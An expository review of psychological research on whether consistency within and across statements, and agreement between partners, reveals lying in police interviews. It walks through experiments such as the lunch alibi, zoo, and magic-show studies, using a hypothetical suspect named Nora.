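*Cues to Deception*, a 2003 review by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, pooled research on 158 possible signs of lying and is the usual reference for how well each one works. The sign closest to consistency within a statement is whether the speaker seems "discrepant" or ambivalent. Across seven estimates, liars seemed more so than truth tellers by 0.34 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar would seem more discrepant than a randomly chosen truth teller about 59% of the time.

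Besides contradictions, that entry includes speakers who seem ambivalent or whose face and voice seem to convey different things. A liar could score high on it without giving two conflicting details.

Other researchers have since questioned such estimates. Simulations in *Lessons From Pinocchio* indicate that many published effects for signs of lying may be greatly inflated because there are few estimates, the studies are small and journals prefer positive results. For example, suppose the true difference is 0.2 and many laboratories each test 20 liars and 20 truth tellers. With groups that small, a difference must be at least about 0.64 to be statistically significant. If journals publish only significant results, every published study in favour of the cue will report at least three times the true effect, and so will their average.

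We can't tell from this whether 0.34 is too high, but it rests on only seven estimates, and the more recent pooled figure for within-statement consistency in *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* is 0.22, mainly because of rare contradictions. Researchers have sometimes been more confident in the cue than the evidence justified. Walczyk and colleagues gave a formal hypothesis for every sign of lying in their mock crime except inconsistency, which they considered well established, and then found the borderline result described above.

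### Monday's lunch

In most of these experiments, the liar has to invent something, but a liar can also describe a real event and change its date. For example, Nora could describe Monday's lunch with Tom as if it happened on Tuesday.

Liars often borrow from real life in this way. Walczyk, Igou and colleagues write that liars slightly alter a true memory when they can, because the altered memory is more plausible than an invented story and takes less effort to produce. They also describe a model by Sporer and Schwandt, in which liars either make up a story or adapt one from past experience or from general knowledge of how such events usually go. Staying close to the truth was also among the fifteen strategies of the 299 mock suspects.

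Nora could answer from memory in the interviews described so far. If the detective asks rapid questions about where she sat, who ordered first and what Tom ate, the true answers come to mind automatically, and they are the ones she wants to give, so she doesn't have to hold anything back or make anything up. If the detective asks her to describe the walk in reverse, she remembers the street. She can add as much detail as the detective likes, including details she has never rehearsed, and they will agree with one another because they all come from the same lunch.

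Suppose, as in the rapid-question example, that 2% of truthful answers and 17% of invented answers produce a contradiction. Over 40 questions, an honest person would average 0.8 contradictions, and someone who invented every answer would average 6.8. If Nora has to invent only two answers, because only two depend on the day, she would average 1.1. No detective could reliably distinguish her from an honest person by counting contradictions in a single interview.

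The best place to look for contradictions is where the lunch Nora borrowed from Monday joins her real account of Tuesday. She has to say what she did just before and after lunch, and she may mix up her memories of the two days. For example, she might say that she came back from lunch soaked, remembering Monday's rain, and later that she spent the lunch hour in the sun, remembering Tuesday. Walczyk and colleagues suspected the same weakness in their rehearsed liars, who had prepared their lies but not the connections to everything else. A careful liar has few such connections to manage, however. If Nora says only that it rained, when Tuesday was dry, her statement is false but doesn't contradict anything else she has said.

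An innocent Nora could easily do worse than a guilty one, especially if she eats at the Italian place every week and mixes up the lunches. She has to describe the lunch she had on the day of the theft, while a guilty Nora can describe whichever lunch she remembers best.

Laboratory studies may miss this advantage, because the experimenter often chooses the alibi. In Masip and colleagues' study, guilty students had to claim they had done tasks in an office they had not been in, and liars in lunch experiments had to describe a meal that never took place. A suspect who can choose an alibi would probably choose one that needs less invention, so these studies may overstate how often real liars contradict themselves.

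## Repeated interviews with the same person

If a suspect describes a lunch on Tuesday without contradicting herself, a detective can ask her about it again on Thursday. In 1999 Granhag and Strömwall argued that liars may find it easier than truthful people to stay consistent across such interviews, although a real lunch would seem easier to describe the same way twice than an invented one.

### The repeat versus reconstruct hypothesis

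Montaigne remarked that a liar needs a good memory, and Granhag and Strömwall think that good liars know this. A guilty Nora expects the police to compare her statements, so she settles her story before the first interview, keeps track of what she says and tries to say the same on Thursday. An innocent Nora has no reason to study her last statement. When the detective asks again, she thinks back to the lunch, not to Tuesday's interview, and pieces it together from memory. Some details drop out and others come to mind for the first time. Honest accounts should therefore vary at least as much as invented ones, because truth tellers reconstruct the event while liars repeat their story.

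Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose an innocent Nora remembers 20 details of the lunch and has a 60% chance of mentioning each one in any interview. She gives about 12 details on Tuesday. On Thursday she repeats about 7 of them, drops 5 and adds 5 others. A guilty Nora has memorised a story with 12 details and has a 90% chance of mentioning each. She gives about 11 on Tuesday, and on Thursday she repeats 10 of them, drops one and adds one. The guilty Nora has repeated 90% of her first account, compared with 60% for the innocent Nora.

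The 90% is not guaranteed, however, because a liar can forget parts of her own story. If the guilty Nora had only a 50% chance of mentioning each detail, she would seem less consistent than the innocent Nora. The hypothesis assumes that liars repeat the details of a prepared story more reliably than honest people happen to mention the same details twice.

The strong version of the hypothesis is that liars repeat more details than truth tellers, drop fewer and add fewer. The weak version is that liars are no less consistent than truth tellers. The weak version is hard to test because a small experiment will usually show no significant difference whether or not there is one. The clearest evidence against both versions would be an experiment in which liars have time to prepare, the interviewer asks the same open question twice, and truth tellers still repeat clearly more details. Evidence that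 liars don't try to be consistent would also count against the hypothesis.

Liars do seem to try to be consistent across interviews. In a 2012 experiment by Leins and colleagues, 88% of the liars said they had aimed for consistency in their second interview, compared with 42% of the truth tellers. Deeb, Vrij and colleagues (2016) asked an open question about strategy in *Suspects' Consistency in Statements Concerning Two Events*. Consistency was mentioned by 45% of liars and 8% of truth tellers, while more than half of the truth tellers said they had tried to give as much detail as they could.

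### Three interviews in eleven days

For *Deception Detection Based on Repeated Interrogations*, Granhag and Strömwall (2001) had 24 students watch a staged violent incident. Twelve then had to describe it truthfully, and the other twelve had to lie to protect the attackers. An interrogator questioned each witness three times over 11 days.

In a 2002 article, the researchers compared the three statements of half the witnesses in each group, apparently six liars and six truth tellers. They focused on four kinds of information that would matter to the police, such as what had set off the conflict. They found no direct contradictions in any of the statements. Liars and truth tellers repeated and dropped similar shares of their details, but the liars added significantly more new ones.

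The absence of contradictions is surprising, because the honest police students in the study by Krix and colleagues contradicted themselves about four times each when describing a two-minute film. The narrow coding probably explains much of the difference, since few people forget who started a fight and a liar would prepare an answer to that question.

The similar shares of repetitions and omissions are weak evidence for the hypothesis because the groups were small. In a comparison of averages between six liars and six truth tellers, a difference would have needed to be about 1.3 standard deviations to reach significance. Most real differences between liars and truth tellers are much smaller.

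The interrogators and 144 observers also tried to work out who was lying. Six observers watched each witness on video. Both groups did poorly, and the interrogators had a pronounced tendency to believe the witnesses. Observers who saw all three interviews before judging did no better than those who saw one.

That is what one would expect if the observers were looking for changes in the story. Consistency is the reason people most often give when they judge a series of statements by one suspect, but here neither the liars nor the truth tellers contradicted themselves.

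One group of observers, who judged each witness after the first interview and again after seeing the other two, did make significantly better judgments the second time. Either the later interviews contained something useful or the observers benefited from considering the question twice, perhaps because people who have already committed to a verdict watch the next interview more critically. The result doesn't show that they used consistency to improve.

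### A lunch and a magic show

Granhag and Strömwall's next experiment resembles Nora's case. In *Partners in crime* (2003), Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson interrogated 10 pairs of people who had eaten lunch together and 10 pairs who had only agreed to say they had. They questioned everyone twice so they could compare each person's two accounts.

Forty people produced three contradictions in total. The liars and truth tellers again did not differ significantly in repetitions or omissions, but this time the truth tellers added more new information. The researchers also asked 120 other people to rate the consistency of the statements from 1 to 10. The liars scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant.

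The strongest result supporting the hypothesis comes from children. In 2005 Strömwall and Granhag interviewed 11-year-olds twice, a week apart, about a magic show that some had seen and others had only imagined. Those who had only imagined it gave more consistent accounts. They dropped and added significantly fewer details between interviews and repeated slightly more.

It is unclear how far this result applies to suspects, because a child who has imagined a magic show on request has not planned a deception and has little to fear from the interviewer. It does support the part of the argument about memory, since the accounts that changed came from the children who had a real event to remember.

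### Why the liars added details in 2002

According to the hypothesis, liars should add no more details than truth tellers, but in the experiment with the violent incident they added more. One explanation is that the truth tellers in that experiment had plenty of time to prepare, whereas those in the lunch and magic show experiments had none. An honest witness who goes over an event several times beforehand may settle on one version and repeat it, much as a liar would.

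Preparation explains why the truth tellers added little, but it doesn't fully explain why the liars added more. If preparation makes an honest witness behave like a liar, the two groups should add about the same amount, so something else must have led the liars to add more.

There are at least three possible explanations. The liars had also seen the incident, so they could reveal harmless true details from memory a few at a time. They may also have had to make up answers to questions they had not foreseen, and each such answer counts as a commission if it first appears in a later interview. Or the result may be due to chance, since one talkative liar in a group of six can change it. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

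The officers surveyed by Deeb and colleagues tended to take new details as a sign of honesty. A detective who did the same would have believed the liars who covered for the attackers.

### A new interviewer and a story told backwards

Several later experiments tried to make repetition harder for the liar. For *The devil is in the detail* (2019), Hudson, Vrij and colleagues let 130 people choose between an envelope marked "liar" and one marked "truth teller", then recruited another 30 as liars to even up the numbers. The 87 truth tellers watched six and a half minutes of a BBC documentary about caterpillars and butterflies. The 73 liars stole a USB stick from an empty room and used it on a computer. They were given a one-page summary of the documentary and had to claim they had been watching it.

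An interviewer asked each participant to describe the documentary and then left the room. Nobody had warned the participants about a second interview. Three minutes later, either the same man or a different one came in, said there was a problem with the statement and asked for the description again. Half the participants had to give it in reverse order.

The liars and truth tellers did not differ significantly in how many details they repeated or dropped, but the truth tellers added more. Contradictions were too rare to analyse, so a detective looking only for them could not have told the groups apart. The researchers concluded that the liars were, if anything, slightly more consistent, which is true if added details count as inconsistencies.

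Neither asking for the story in reverse order nor changing the interviewer exposed the liars. Reverse order made accounts less consistent. People who told the story in the original order repeated about 61 details and dropped 63, while those who told it backwards repeated 45 and dropped 99. Liars who told it backwards dropped many more details than liars who kept the original order (97 compared with 58), but their omissions did not differ significantly from those of truth tellers who also told it backwards. Changing the interviewer had no significant effect on repetitions or omissions. Participants added more details when the same man came back (45 compared with 33), perhaps because they thought he was not satisfied with their first answer.

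In an earlier experiment, Shaw and colleagues asked people about a mock security meeting, first in chronological order and then in reverse. In half the interviews, new interviewers took over halfway through. Truth tellers repeated more than liars when the interviewers changed, but not when they stayed the same. Hudson and colleagues could not replicate this, and they point to two differences between the experiments. Shaw's liars had to make up their own accounts, and Shaw's coders scored statements on 18 key points and then rated their consistency, while Hudson's coders counted every detail.

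The first difference seems important because a liar who has read a summary has something definite to remember. She is more like someone who heard about a lunch from a friend than someone who invented one. Many liars in the United Kingdom would also know what a BBC nature documentary sounds like. But real suspects also choose alibis they know something about, so the summary may make the experiment more realistic.

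### Plans, and statements in writing

Police sometimes question people about their plans. In *Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent* (2016), Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues interviewed 60 people three times about their plans in two mock security settings. Truth tellers described their real plans, and liars gave a cover story to hide a criminal one. The researchers describe the two groups as strikingly similar in their repetitions, omissions and commissions.

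This fits the weak version of the hypothesis, though perhaps for a different reason from the one Granhag and Strömwall gave in 1999. An honest person who describes a plan has no past event to reconstruct. She may repeat the plan just as a liar repeats a cover story, so there would be little reason to expect the two groups to differ in consistency.

Contradictions were also too rare to analyse in *Complications and consistency* (Porter, Morrison and colleagues, 2023), which used written statements. The study asked 127 people to write about a trip from the past year. Of these, 65 had taken the trip and 62 made it up. They then watched four and a half minutes of the television series *House* and wrote their statements again without seeing the first version.

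| Average per person | Truth tellers | Liars |
|---|---|---|
| Details repeated | 55.6 | 51.7 |
| Details dropped | 11.6 | 15.2 |
| Details added | 12.7 | 11.1 |

None of these differences was significant. The truth tellers repeated about 83% of the details in their first statement and the liars about 77%, so this small difference went against the strong version of the hypothesis. The data don't rule out a medium-sized difference in omissions, since the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.11 standard deviations in one direction to 0.59 in the other.

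Half of the participants also received instructions meant to widen the gap by getting truth tellers to write more and liars to hold back. The instructions warned participants that readers could not see whether they were honest and that longer, more detailed statements make it easier to tell. Truth tellers who received the instructions added about 23 new details on average, compared with 4 without them. But liars also added more, about 15 compared with 7.

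Porter and colleagues then tested how well each kind of detail identified the liars. They judged each person with a rule built from everyone else's data, to guard against rules that work only for the people they were built from. The rules were right 50% to 55% of the time with the special instructions and 43% to 64% of the time without them. Guessing would be right about half the time.

The liars rated their own first statements as 32% true on average, though nobody had told them to mix truth into the story. Many of them probably changed details of a trip they had taken, as Nora could do with Monday's lunch.

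### A result against the hypothesis

The two-event experiment by Haneen Deeb and colleagues, part of Deeb's thesis, had the opposite result. All 150 participants watched a four-minute video call in which three undercover agents discussed a trip to Prague and then a plan to hide a listening device in a suspected terrorist's workplace. Half of the participants reported both discussions truthfully. The others told the truth about Prague but made up a different plan for the device. All participants could prepare for as long as they wanted.

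In the first interview, everyone described each discussion freely. The interviewer then left them with a crossword for ten minutes and came back for a second interview in one of three formats. Some people gave another free description, some answered questions about one discussion at a time, and some answered questions that switched back and forth between the two discussions. The table gives the results for the discussion about the device.

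| Second interview | How many more details truth tellers repeated, in standard deviations | Chance that a random truth teller repeats more than a random liar | People correctly classified by repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free description again | 0.68 | 68% | 58% |
| One discussion at a time | 0.85 | 75% | 70% |
| Switching between discussions | 1.48 | 85% | 78% |

The article's abstract wrongly reports that liars made more repetitions. According to the results, truth tellers made more in all three formats.

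The result in the first row is the hardest to reconcile with Granhag and Strömwall's account. Although the liars had time to prepare and the interviewer asked the same open question twice, the truth tellers repeated more. Truth tellers also gave more details in their first account (about 44 compared with 37), but the results were similar when the researchers analysed repetitions as a share of that account. The estimate is imprecise, with 25 people per cell and a confidence interval from 0.11 to 1.25.

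The liars also repeated fewer details about Prague, by 0.62 standard deviations, although they were telling the truth about it. Forgetting an invented story therefore can't explain this difference. Deeb and colleagues suggest that lying about one topic used up some of the attention the liars needed for the other, and that some liars held back on purpose so that their true account would look no better than their false one. One liar reported hesitating over the Prague trip in case they later hesitated over the device.

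If the second explanation is right, the liars were trying to be consistent between topics rather than between interviews. They repeated similar numbers of details about the true topic and the false one. The 1999 argument concerns a suspect with one story, and a suspect with two may have other concerns. Even so, this is evidence against the hypothesis, because real suspects often mix true and false topics, and a theory that works only for a single, separate lie would cover few police interviews.

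Switching between topics ranks first in the table, but the ranking may be partly chance, because the gap between liars and truth tellers did not differ significantly between formats (p = 0.41). Switching also made honest people less consistent. Across both groups, participants repeated about 25 details about the device when the questions switched between topics and 31 when they described it freely again. If Nora were innocent and repeated this little, a detective with no other suspects to compare her with might think she was lying.

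### Differences that small studies miss

The next table shows which group produced more of each type of detail in the seven experiments.

| Experiment | Repetitions | Omissions | Commissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent incident (2002) | no clear difference | no clear difference | liars |
| Lunch, Granhag and colleagues | no clear difference | no clear difference | truth tellers |
| Magic show (2005) | liars, slightly | truth tellers | truth tellers |
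| Documentary, Hudson and colleagues | no clear difference | no clear difference | truth tellers |
| Future plans, Granhag and colleagues | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Written trip, Porter and colleagues | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Two discussions, Deeb and colleagues | truth tellers | liars | too few to compare |

The documentary experiment, with 160 people, had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations between liars and truth tellers, and the written-trip experiment, with 127 people, had the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.5. Both could easily have missed smaller differences in either direction, so their finding of no clear difference is better evidence that repetition is a poor guide to honesty than that liars and truth tellers are equally consistent.

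Truth tellers added more details in three of the six experiments that could compare additions, and liars added more in one. Ewens and colleagues asked non-native speakers to tell a story in reverse, often through an interpreter. There, too, liars added fewer details than truth tellers, though they repeated as many. If this pattern is real, a detective who counts every new detail as an inconsistency will tend to suspect truth tellers.

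### Conditions that help the liar

The questions in the violent incident experiment were about central matters, for which a liar is most likely to have prepared answers. Nora knows the detective will ask where she was, who was with her and when she left. If he asks only those questions again on Thursday, she can recite the answers. Her memory of where the coats hung would be less reliable, but so would an innocent person's, as the refugees' changing peripheral details suggest.

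A short gap between accounts also helps liars stay consistent. In the later experiments the second account came three to ten minutes after the first, when liars could still remember most of what they had said. Hudson and colleagues suspect that this is why telling the story backwards was no harder for their liars than for their truth tellers. But a longer gap may not be enough by itself to make liars less consistent. The liars who protected the attackers kept their central claims free of contradictions for 11 days, and the children who had only imagined the magic show were still the more consistent group after a week.

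Someone who expects another interview can prepare for it. A guilty Nora could go home on Tuesday, write down what she told the detective and reread it on Thursday morning. An innocent Nora could do the same but has less reason to. Hudson and colleagues' liars did about as well as the truth tellers without any warning, so a liar may not need one if the second interview follows within minutes.

None of these experiments varied the questions, the gap between interviews and whether people were warned one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes. Masip and colleagues changed all three at once when they asked their students about the contents of an office a week later, without warning.

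A liar also benefits from knowing the place in her alibi. In another experiment in *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception*, 144 people visited a restaurant for either ten minutes or thirty seconds so that they could use it as an alibi. Two interviews then tested their memory of its layout. Some of the liars had learned about the interview technique before they committed a mock crime, and they gave more details than the truth tellers did. The groups did not differ in consistency, and Deeb concluded that familiarity with an event seems to help liars and truth tellers alike. If Nora eats at the Italian place every week, her answers about the tables and the window will agree however often the detective asks, whether or not she was there on Tuesday.

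## Partners who tell the same story

If Nora is guilty, she can keep her own story consistent by rehearsing it, but her alibi also depends on Tom's account. Police usually question suspects separately, which lets them check whether the accounts match.

### Why separating suspects looks like a strong test

Suppose the detective puts Nora and Tom in separate rooms and asks each of them the same five questions about the lunch, such as what Tom ate and who paid. With invented numbers, two people who really ate together give the same answer to any one question 90% of the time. Two liars who never discussed the question have to guess, and they match 20% of the time. Two liars who agreed on an answer beforehand match 95% of the time. If the questions are independent of one another, the chances of a match are:

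| Pair | One question | All five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 59% |
| Lying, with no chance to confer | 20% | 0.03% |
| Lying, with answers agreed beforehand | 95% | 77% |

If no lying pair could confer, five matches would have a diagnostic value for honesty of about 1,800, and the detective could more or less stop investigating Nora. If every lying pair had agreed on the answers, the value would be 0.76, and five matches would be weak evidence of lying. Even a few prepared pairs would greatly weaken the test, since the value would fall to about 8 if only one lying pair in ten had agreed on the answers.

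Separating suspects is therefore a strong test only if they could not have agreed on their answers beforehand, which lying partners usually try to do. According to Vernham and colleagues, they prepare a joint alibi, work out answers to likely questions, and keep the story simple so that there is less to contradict. Honest groups mostly plan to tell everything they remember, and expect their accounts to match without any effort. The Al Qaeda Handbook, a terrorist training manual that police in Manchester found in 2000, contains similar advice: members should practise answers to a list of expected questions, and if interrogators claim that another member has talked, the suspect should agree and add nothing.

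Partners do have one disadvantage, which is that they can't safely improvise, because each has to guess what the other would say to the same question. The problem grows quickly with group size, since two suspects have one pair of accounts to keep consistent and four suspects have six. But most experiments have used only two people.

### The zoo and the lunch

Willem Wagenaar and Dalderop were the first to test agreement between partners, in 1994. Six pairs of people went to the zoo, six other pairs invented a visit, and the researchers interviewed everyone individually. Partners who had invented the visit agreed with each other significantly more than partners who had been there. Agreement had a diagnostic value for honesty of 0.5, meaning it was half as common among the honest pairs as among the lying pairs. With equal numbers of details from both groups, taking each match as a sign of honesty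 would have been wrong about two times in three.

Granhag and colleagues got a similar result with the 20 pairs who described a lunch. As they had predicted, lying partners' accounts shared significantly more themes than honest partners' accounts.

The repeat versus reconstruct hypothesis explains fairly well why lying partners can give matching accounts. They share one story, while honest partners have separate memories and may have noticed different things, for example because one was facing the street and the other the kitchen.

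Two honest accounts of the same event can differ considerably. Suppose Nora and Tom each have a 70% chance of mentioning any given detail of a real lunch, and neither one's choice affects the other's. On average, they will both mention 49% of the details, only one of them will mention 42%, and neither will mention 9%. So 46% of the details that come up (42 ÷ 91) will come from only one of them, although both have good memories and neither has lied.

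Witnesses to the same event can report many different details. In *Consistency amongst pairs*, Deck, Brubacher and colleagues (2023) studied pairs of children who had attended the same science event, where someone tried to coax them into breaking the rules. Interviewers later questioned each child alone, twice. Between 32% and 55% of the details came from only one child in the pair. The amount of agreement varied with the children's age, the delay before the interview, how central the details were and how forthcoming the children were. Deck and colleagues regard such differences as a natural result of memory and advise caution about using agreement as a sign of credibility.

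The zoo and lunch experiments together included only 32 pairs, so they are weak evidence that lying adults generally agree more than honest ones. Later experiments with ordinary questions mostly found no clear difference. In 2009 Vrij and colleagues found that honest and lying pairs matched about equally well on expected questions about a lunch, though the liars contradicted each other more on unexpected questions. In a 2012 experiment with groups of three, guilty and innocent groups did not differ significantly when the interviewer presented the evidence at the start.

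Most of this research measures overlap rather than contradiction. Honest partners can score poorly on overlap without disagreeing about anything, as when Nora mentions the soup and Tom mentions the coats. In Sakrisvold's written cases, readers penalized only contradictions. If detectives react the same way, honest partners may not suffer much for remembering different things. The bigger risk is that detectives believe a lying pair because they find no contradictions.

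### How judges use agreement between partners

Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson (2003), in *Deception among pairs*, asked 120 students to judge the statements of 10 honest and 10 lying pairs who claimed to have had lunch together. The students most often cited consistency within the pair as the reason for their verdicts. Their accuracy was modest, and none of the cues they named had much diagnostic value. Students who had access to more statements were no more accurate than those who had fewer.

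More statements may have failed to help because the liars agreed so well. If a student believes the first liar, hearing the partner confirm the story twice will only make the student more confident.

It may matter a little whether judges reach a verdict after each interview or wait until the end. Vernham and colleagues think deciding after each interview is better because it makes judges less inclined to believe everyone. However, the evidence is thin, and in the study by Strömwall and colleagues the difference only approached statistical significance. Accuracy in that study ranged from 52.5% to 70%.

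Other experiments suggest that people give a good deal of weight to agreement. In one, participants rated a witness and the witness's peer as more credible when their reports matched. When the reports conflicted, participants trusted the person who had disclosed something more than the one who had concealed it. People also want an alibi witness to be consistent over time. Sauerland (2017) describes an experiment by Price and Dahl in which participants placed great value on this even when the witness's two statements were five years apart.

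### Children and adolescents

Younger pairs showed the opposite pattern from the adults at the zoo. In an experiment Strömwall and Granhag reported in 2007, half of the pairs of 12- and 13-year-olds met an unknown man, and the other half imagined such a meeting and talked it over together. The pairs who had met him agreed with each other significantly more.

Vredeveldt and Wagenaar (2013), in *Within‐Pair Consistency in Child Witnesses*, found the same with 23 pairs of children aged 8 to 10. Each pair answered questions about one event they had experienced and one they had imagined and discussed. This is a stronger design than comparing two groups of children, because a pair that is generally vague or forgetful will be so about both events. Agreement had a diagnostic value for honesty of 2.0, whereas in the zoo study it was 0.5. Even so, about one in three judgments based on agreement would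 have been wrong.

One proposed explanation is that children are worse at understanding what other people think. A child may not realise that an interviewer will compare the two accounts and treat differences as suspicious. Children may also be worse at controlling what they say. They may find it harder to agree on a single story with someone else because they tend to see things from their own point of view.

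This would help explain the contrast with the magic show experiment, in which 11-year-olds who had only imagined the show were more consistent between interviews than those who had seen it. Repeating a story only requires a child to remember it, while matching a friend's story also requires agreeing on the details and anticipating what the friend will say.

The explanation is more convincing for eight-year-olds than for thirteen-year-olds, who have usually had some practice at coordinating a story. Part of the result may simply be due to younger pairs planning less thoroughly than adults. Vredeveldt and Wagenaar also analysed what the children had said to each other while planning. On topics the partners had discussed, their answers matched each other's about as well for imagined events as for real ones. Researchers have not yet compared children and adults who planned the same things, which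 would help to decide between the two explanations.

Vernham and colleagues report that adults who judged pairs of children were right 62.5% of the time, close to the accuracy they could have reached from the children's agreement alone. The contrast between age groups is also a reason for caution about any single average, and *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* gives an inconclusive pooled estimate for within-group consistency.

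### Alibi witnesses

In most of these experiments, both partners in a lying pair are in the same position, but Nora and Tom might not be. If Nora took the laptop while Tom was at lunch, Tom stole nothing and is lying only to protect her. Vernham and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of group deception and found only one that dealt with an alibi witness.

In *Partners under pressure* (2017), Sakrisvold, Granhag and Mac Giolla compared truthful pairs with lying pairs made up of a perpetrator and an alibi witness. The lying pairs were considerably more consistent. Both groups agreed less about details that were less likely to attract attention, but agreement fell much more among the truth tellers.

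This makes it hard for a detective to decide which details to compare. An honest pair may look less consistent than a lying one on trivial details, such as the colour of the napkins. Honest partners will do better on important details, but those are the ones liars are most likely to have agreed on.

The thesis *Come lie with me* includes this experiment and three later studies. In one of the later studies, Sakrisvold and colleagues used interview tactics designed to improve memory, expecting them to increase the difference between honest and lying pairs. The prediction was reasonable because honest witnesses have real memories that such tactics could improve, but both groups responded in much the same way.

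In another study, the researchers watched pairs prepare for their interviews instead of relying only on what the pairs reported. As expected, the liars focused on establishing a simple story and staying consistent, while the truth tellers focused on being honest and giving detail. But the truth tellers also worked on establishing a story, which the researchers had not predicted.

That result matters for the lunch experiment, where the honest pairs had no time to prepare. In real cases, innocent suspects often have days to talk to each other before the police question them. They may also settle on a common version, which would make the difference between honest and lying pairs smaller than it was in the laboratory.

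Tom may have another advantage if he really did eat at the Italian place, but alone. He can give Nora a true account of the food, the waiter and the weather, and their stories will match wherever the detective checks. The only false detail is that she was there. In another experiment, which used almost the same situation, honest pairs completed a mission together. In the lying pairs, one person completed the mission alone while the other committed a mock theft, and both claimed to have been on the mission. When each person wrote a separate statement, the honest pairs included more checkable details that showed they had been together. For Nora and Tom, such a detail might be a photograph of them at the table or a bill for two meals, either of which would be better evidence than Tom's correct description of the soup.

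### Interviewing partners together

Police can also question partners in the same room. British immigration officers sometimes do this when they suspect a sham marriage, and Canadian customs officers do it with people travelling together. Police officers making house-to-house enquiries often have to.

*Collective interviewing of suspects* reported the first deception experiment on the method, in which researchers interviewed 21 honest pairs and 22 lying pairs about having lunch together in a restaurant. In this and later experiments, honest partners behaved more like people remembering something together. They asked each other questions, looked at each other, corrected each other and finished each other's sentences more often than liars did.

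Vernham and colleagues explain this with transactive memory theory, which psychologists first developed to describe intimate couples. People who share experiences divide up the remembering and know who remembers what. Nora might ask Tom for the name of the street because he is good at names, and Tom might leave the price of the meal to her. Liars have no shared memory of the event, so each has to follow the prepared story and listen for anything that doesn't fit.

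Vernham and colleagues suggest that in joint interviews, liars may work harder to appear united, while honest partners may be readier to interrupt and contradict each other. If two people say they had lunch together, a correction such as "No, that was the week before" could therefore be better evidence that they did than two identical accounts.

These cues could be weaker outside the laboratory. Transactive memory takes time to develop, so two colleagues who ate together once may have little of it. Old friends might finish each other's sentences whether or not their story is true. The advice in the Al Qaeda Handbook is for separate interviews, but liars who came to expect joint ones could rehearse for those too.

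Joint interviews also have drawbacks. Partners can remind each other of forgotten details and correct each other's mistakes, but some experiments have found that people recall less together than they do separately, even after researchers remove the duplicates. Once Tom has heard Nora's version, his agreement with it in a later interview is also much weaker evidence. Vernham and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish the best order, though interviewing partners separately first and together afterwards seems sensible.

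### How two accounts come to agree

When Nora and Tom both say that the waiter was slow, the obvious explanation is that they both waited a long time for their food. But they could also have agreed to say it, or each could have made it up separately from general knowledge of restaurants, since a liar who needs a plausible complaint about a busy lunch hour may well choose slow service. If they agree on something unusual, such as the waiter dropping a tray on the next table, they are much less likely to have made it up separately, but they could still have prepared the story together.

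Honest people can also influence each other. Psychologists call it memory conformity when witnesses adopt what another witness says, regardless of what they remember themselves. If Tom mistakenly recalls a slow waiter from a different lunch, and Nora picks up that detail from him, the detective has two honest witnesses who agree on something false because of Tom's mistake.

Witnesses can also become more accurate by talking to each other. If Nora correctly tells Tom that he had pizza rather than pasta, their accounts will match because she corrected his error. Their agreement is still weaker evidence than it seems, because Tom's statement about the pizza is no longer independent of Nora's.

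A detective can ask each partner, separately and early on, whether they have discussed the lunch and what the other person said about it. Honest partners have no obvious reason to deny that they talked, although they may not remember which details came from whom. If Tom described the lunch to a colleague that same afternoon, before he could have known that anyone suspected Nora, that account is more useful than one he gives after a weekend with her. But if Tom and Nora planned the theft together, they could have agreed on the story beforehand, and even that early account could be part of the plan.

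## Questions the liar did not prepare for

Nora and Tom can agree on an answer beforehand only if they expect the question. If the detective asks about something they did not think of, such as how far their table was from the door, each has to make up an answer alone.

### How an unexpected question works

Liars mostly prepare for the obvious questions, such as where they ate and who paid. An unanticipated question is relevant but not obvious, so a liar is unlikely to have an answer ready.

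Nora then has to quickly invent an answer that is plausible and fits everything she has already said. In the next room, Tom invents his own answer without knowing hers. If the detective asks Nora again on Thursday, she may have forgotten what she said, because she made it up in a hurry and never rehearsed it. If he asks her to draw the restaurant, the drawing may not match her words, because she never pictured the whole place.

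If Nora is honest, she can think back to the restaurant, but that helps only if she noticed how far away the door was. So the best question is one that a liar would not expect but most people who were there could answer.

Suppose the detective asks Nora and Tom five unexpected questions. As in the earlier example, lying partners who have not agreed on an answer match 20% of the time. Honest partners now match only 60% of the time, because people notice different things. If the detective believes a pair only when all five answers match, he will believe just 8% of honest pairs. If he requires at least three matches, he will believe 68% of honest pairs and 6% of lying ones. Three or more matches would have a diagnostic value for honesty of about 12, but he would still suspect nearly a third of honest pairs.

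### Lunch partners and the restaurant door

Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested the idea on pairs who had eaten lunch together in a restaurant and pairs who only claimed to have. An interviewer questioned each person alone, starting with predictable questions about what they had done there. The interviewer then asked harder questions about where the two had sat in relation to the front door, how long the food had taken and in which order they had discussed various topics. Finally, the interviewer asked each person to draw the restaurant's layout.

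Lying partners agreed less than honest ones only on the unexpected questions. According to Bennett and Bennett (2009), a trial lawyers' blog, comparing partners' spoken answers about the layout correctly identified 60% of truth tellers and 80% of liars, while comparing their drawings correctly identified 80% of truth tellers and 75% of liars. A poor match between drawings was therefore 3.75 times as likely among liars as among truth tellers (75 ÷ 20), compared with twice as likely for spoken answers (80 ÷ 40).

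A reader of the blog pointed out that the weaker test would help little if few people lied. If 10% of the people the police question are lying, spatial questions would correctly flag 8% of everyone questioned and wrongly flag 36%, so about four in five of those flagged would be honest.

According to Vernham and colleagues, later studies found the same pattern in groups of adults, in groups of children and in statements about plans. But in one study, truth tellers were also more consistent on the expected questions, so surprise may not explain all of the difference.

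### Drawing the room

Nora can say she had lunch with Tom without mentioning where he sat, but to draw the scene she has to put him somewhere. In a 2011 experiment, Drew Leins and colleagues compared what people said about a restaurant's layout with their own sketches of it. People who had eaten there were more consistent than those who had stolen money from a purse and used lunch there as an alibi.

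That result has two possible explanations. Drawing may be hard for liars in itself, or they may struggle to turn a spoken story into a picture. Leins, Fisher and Vrij (2012), in *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility*, separated these explanations in a study of 96 students. Each student received a list of five tasks to do in a windowless room, such as solving a puzzle and signing a log book. Half found the door unlocked and did the tasks. The others found it locked, waited five minutes, and came back and claimed to have done them. The instructions named the objects in the room, so the liars knew what was there but not where it was.

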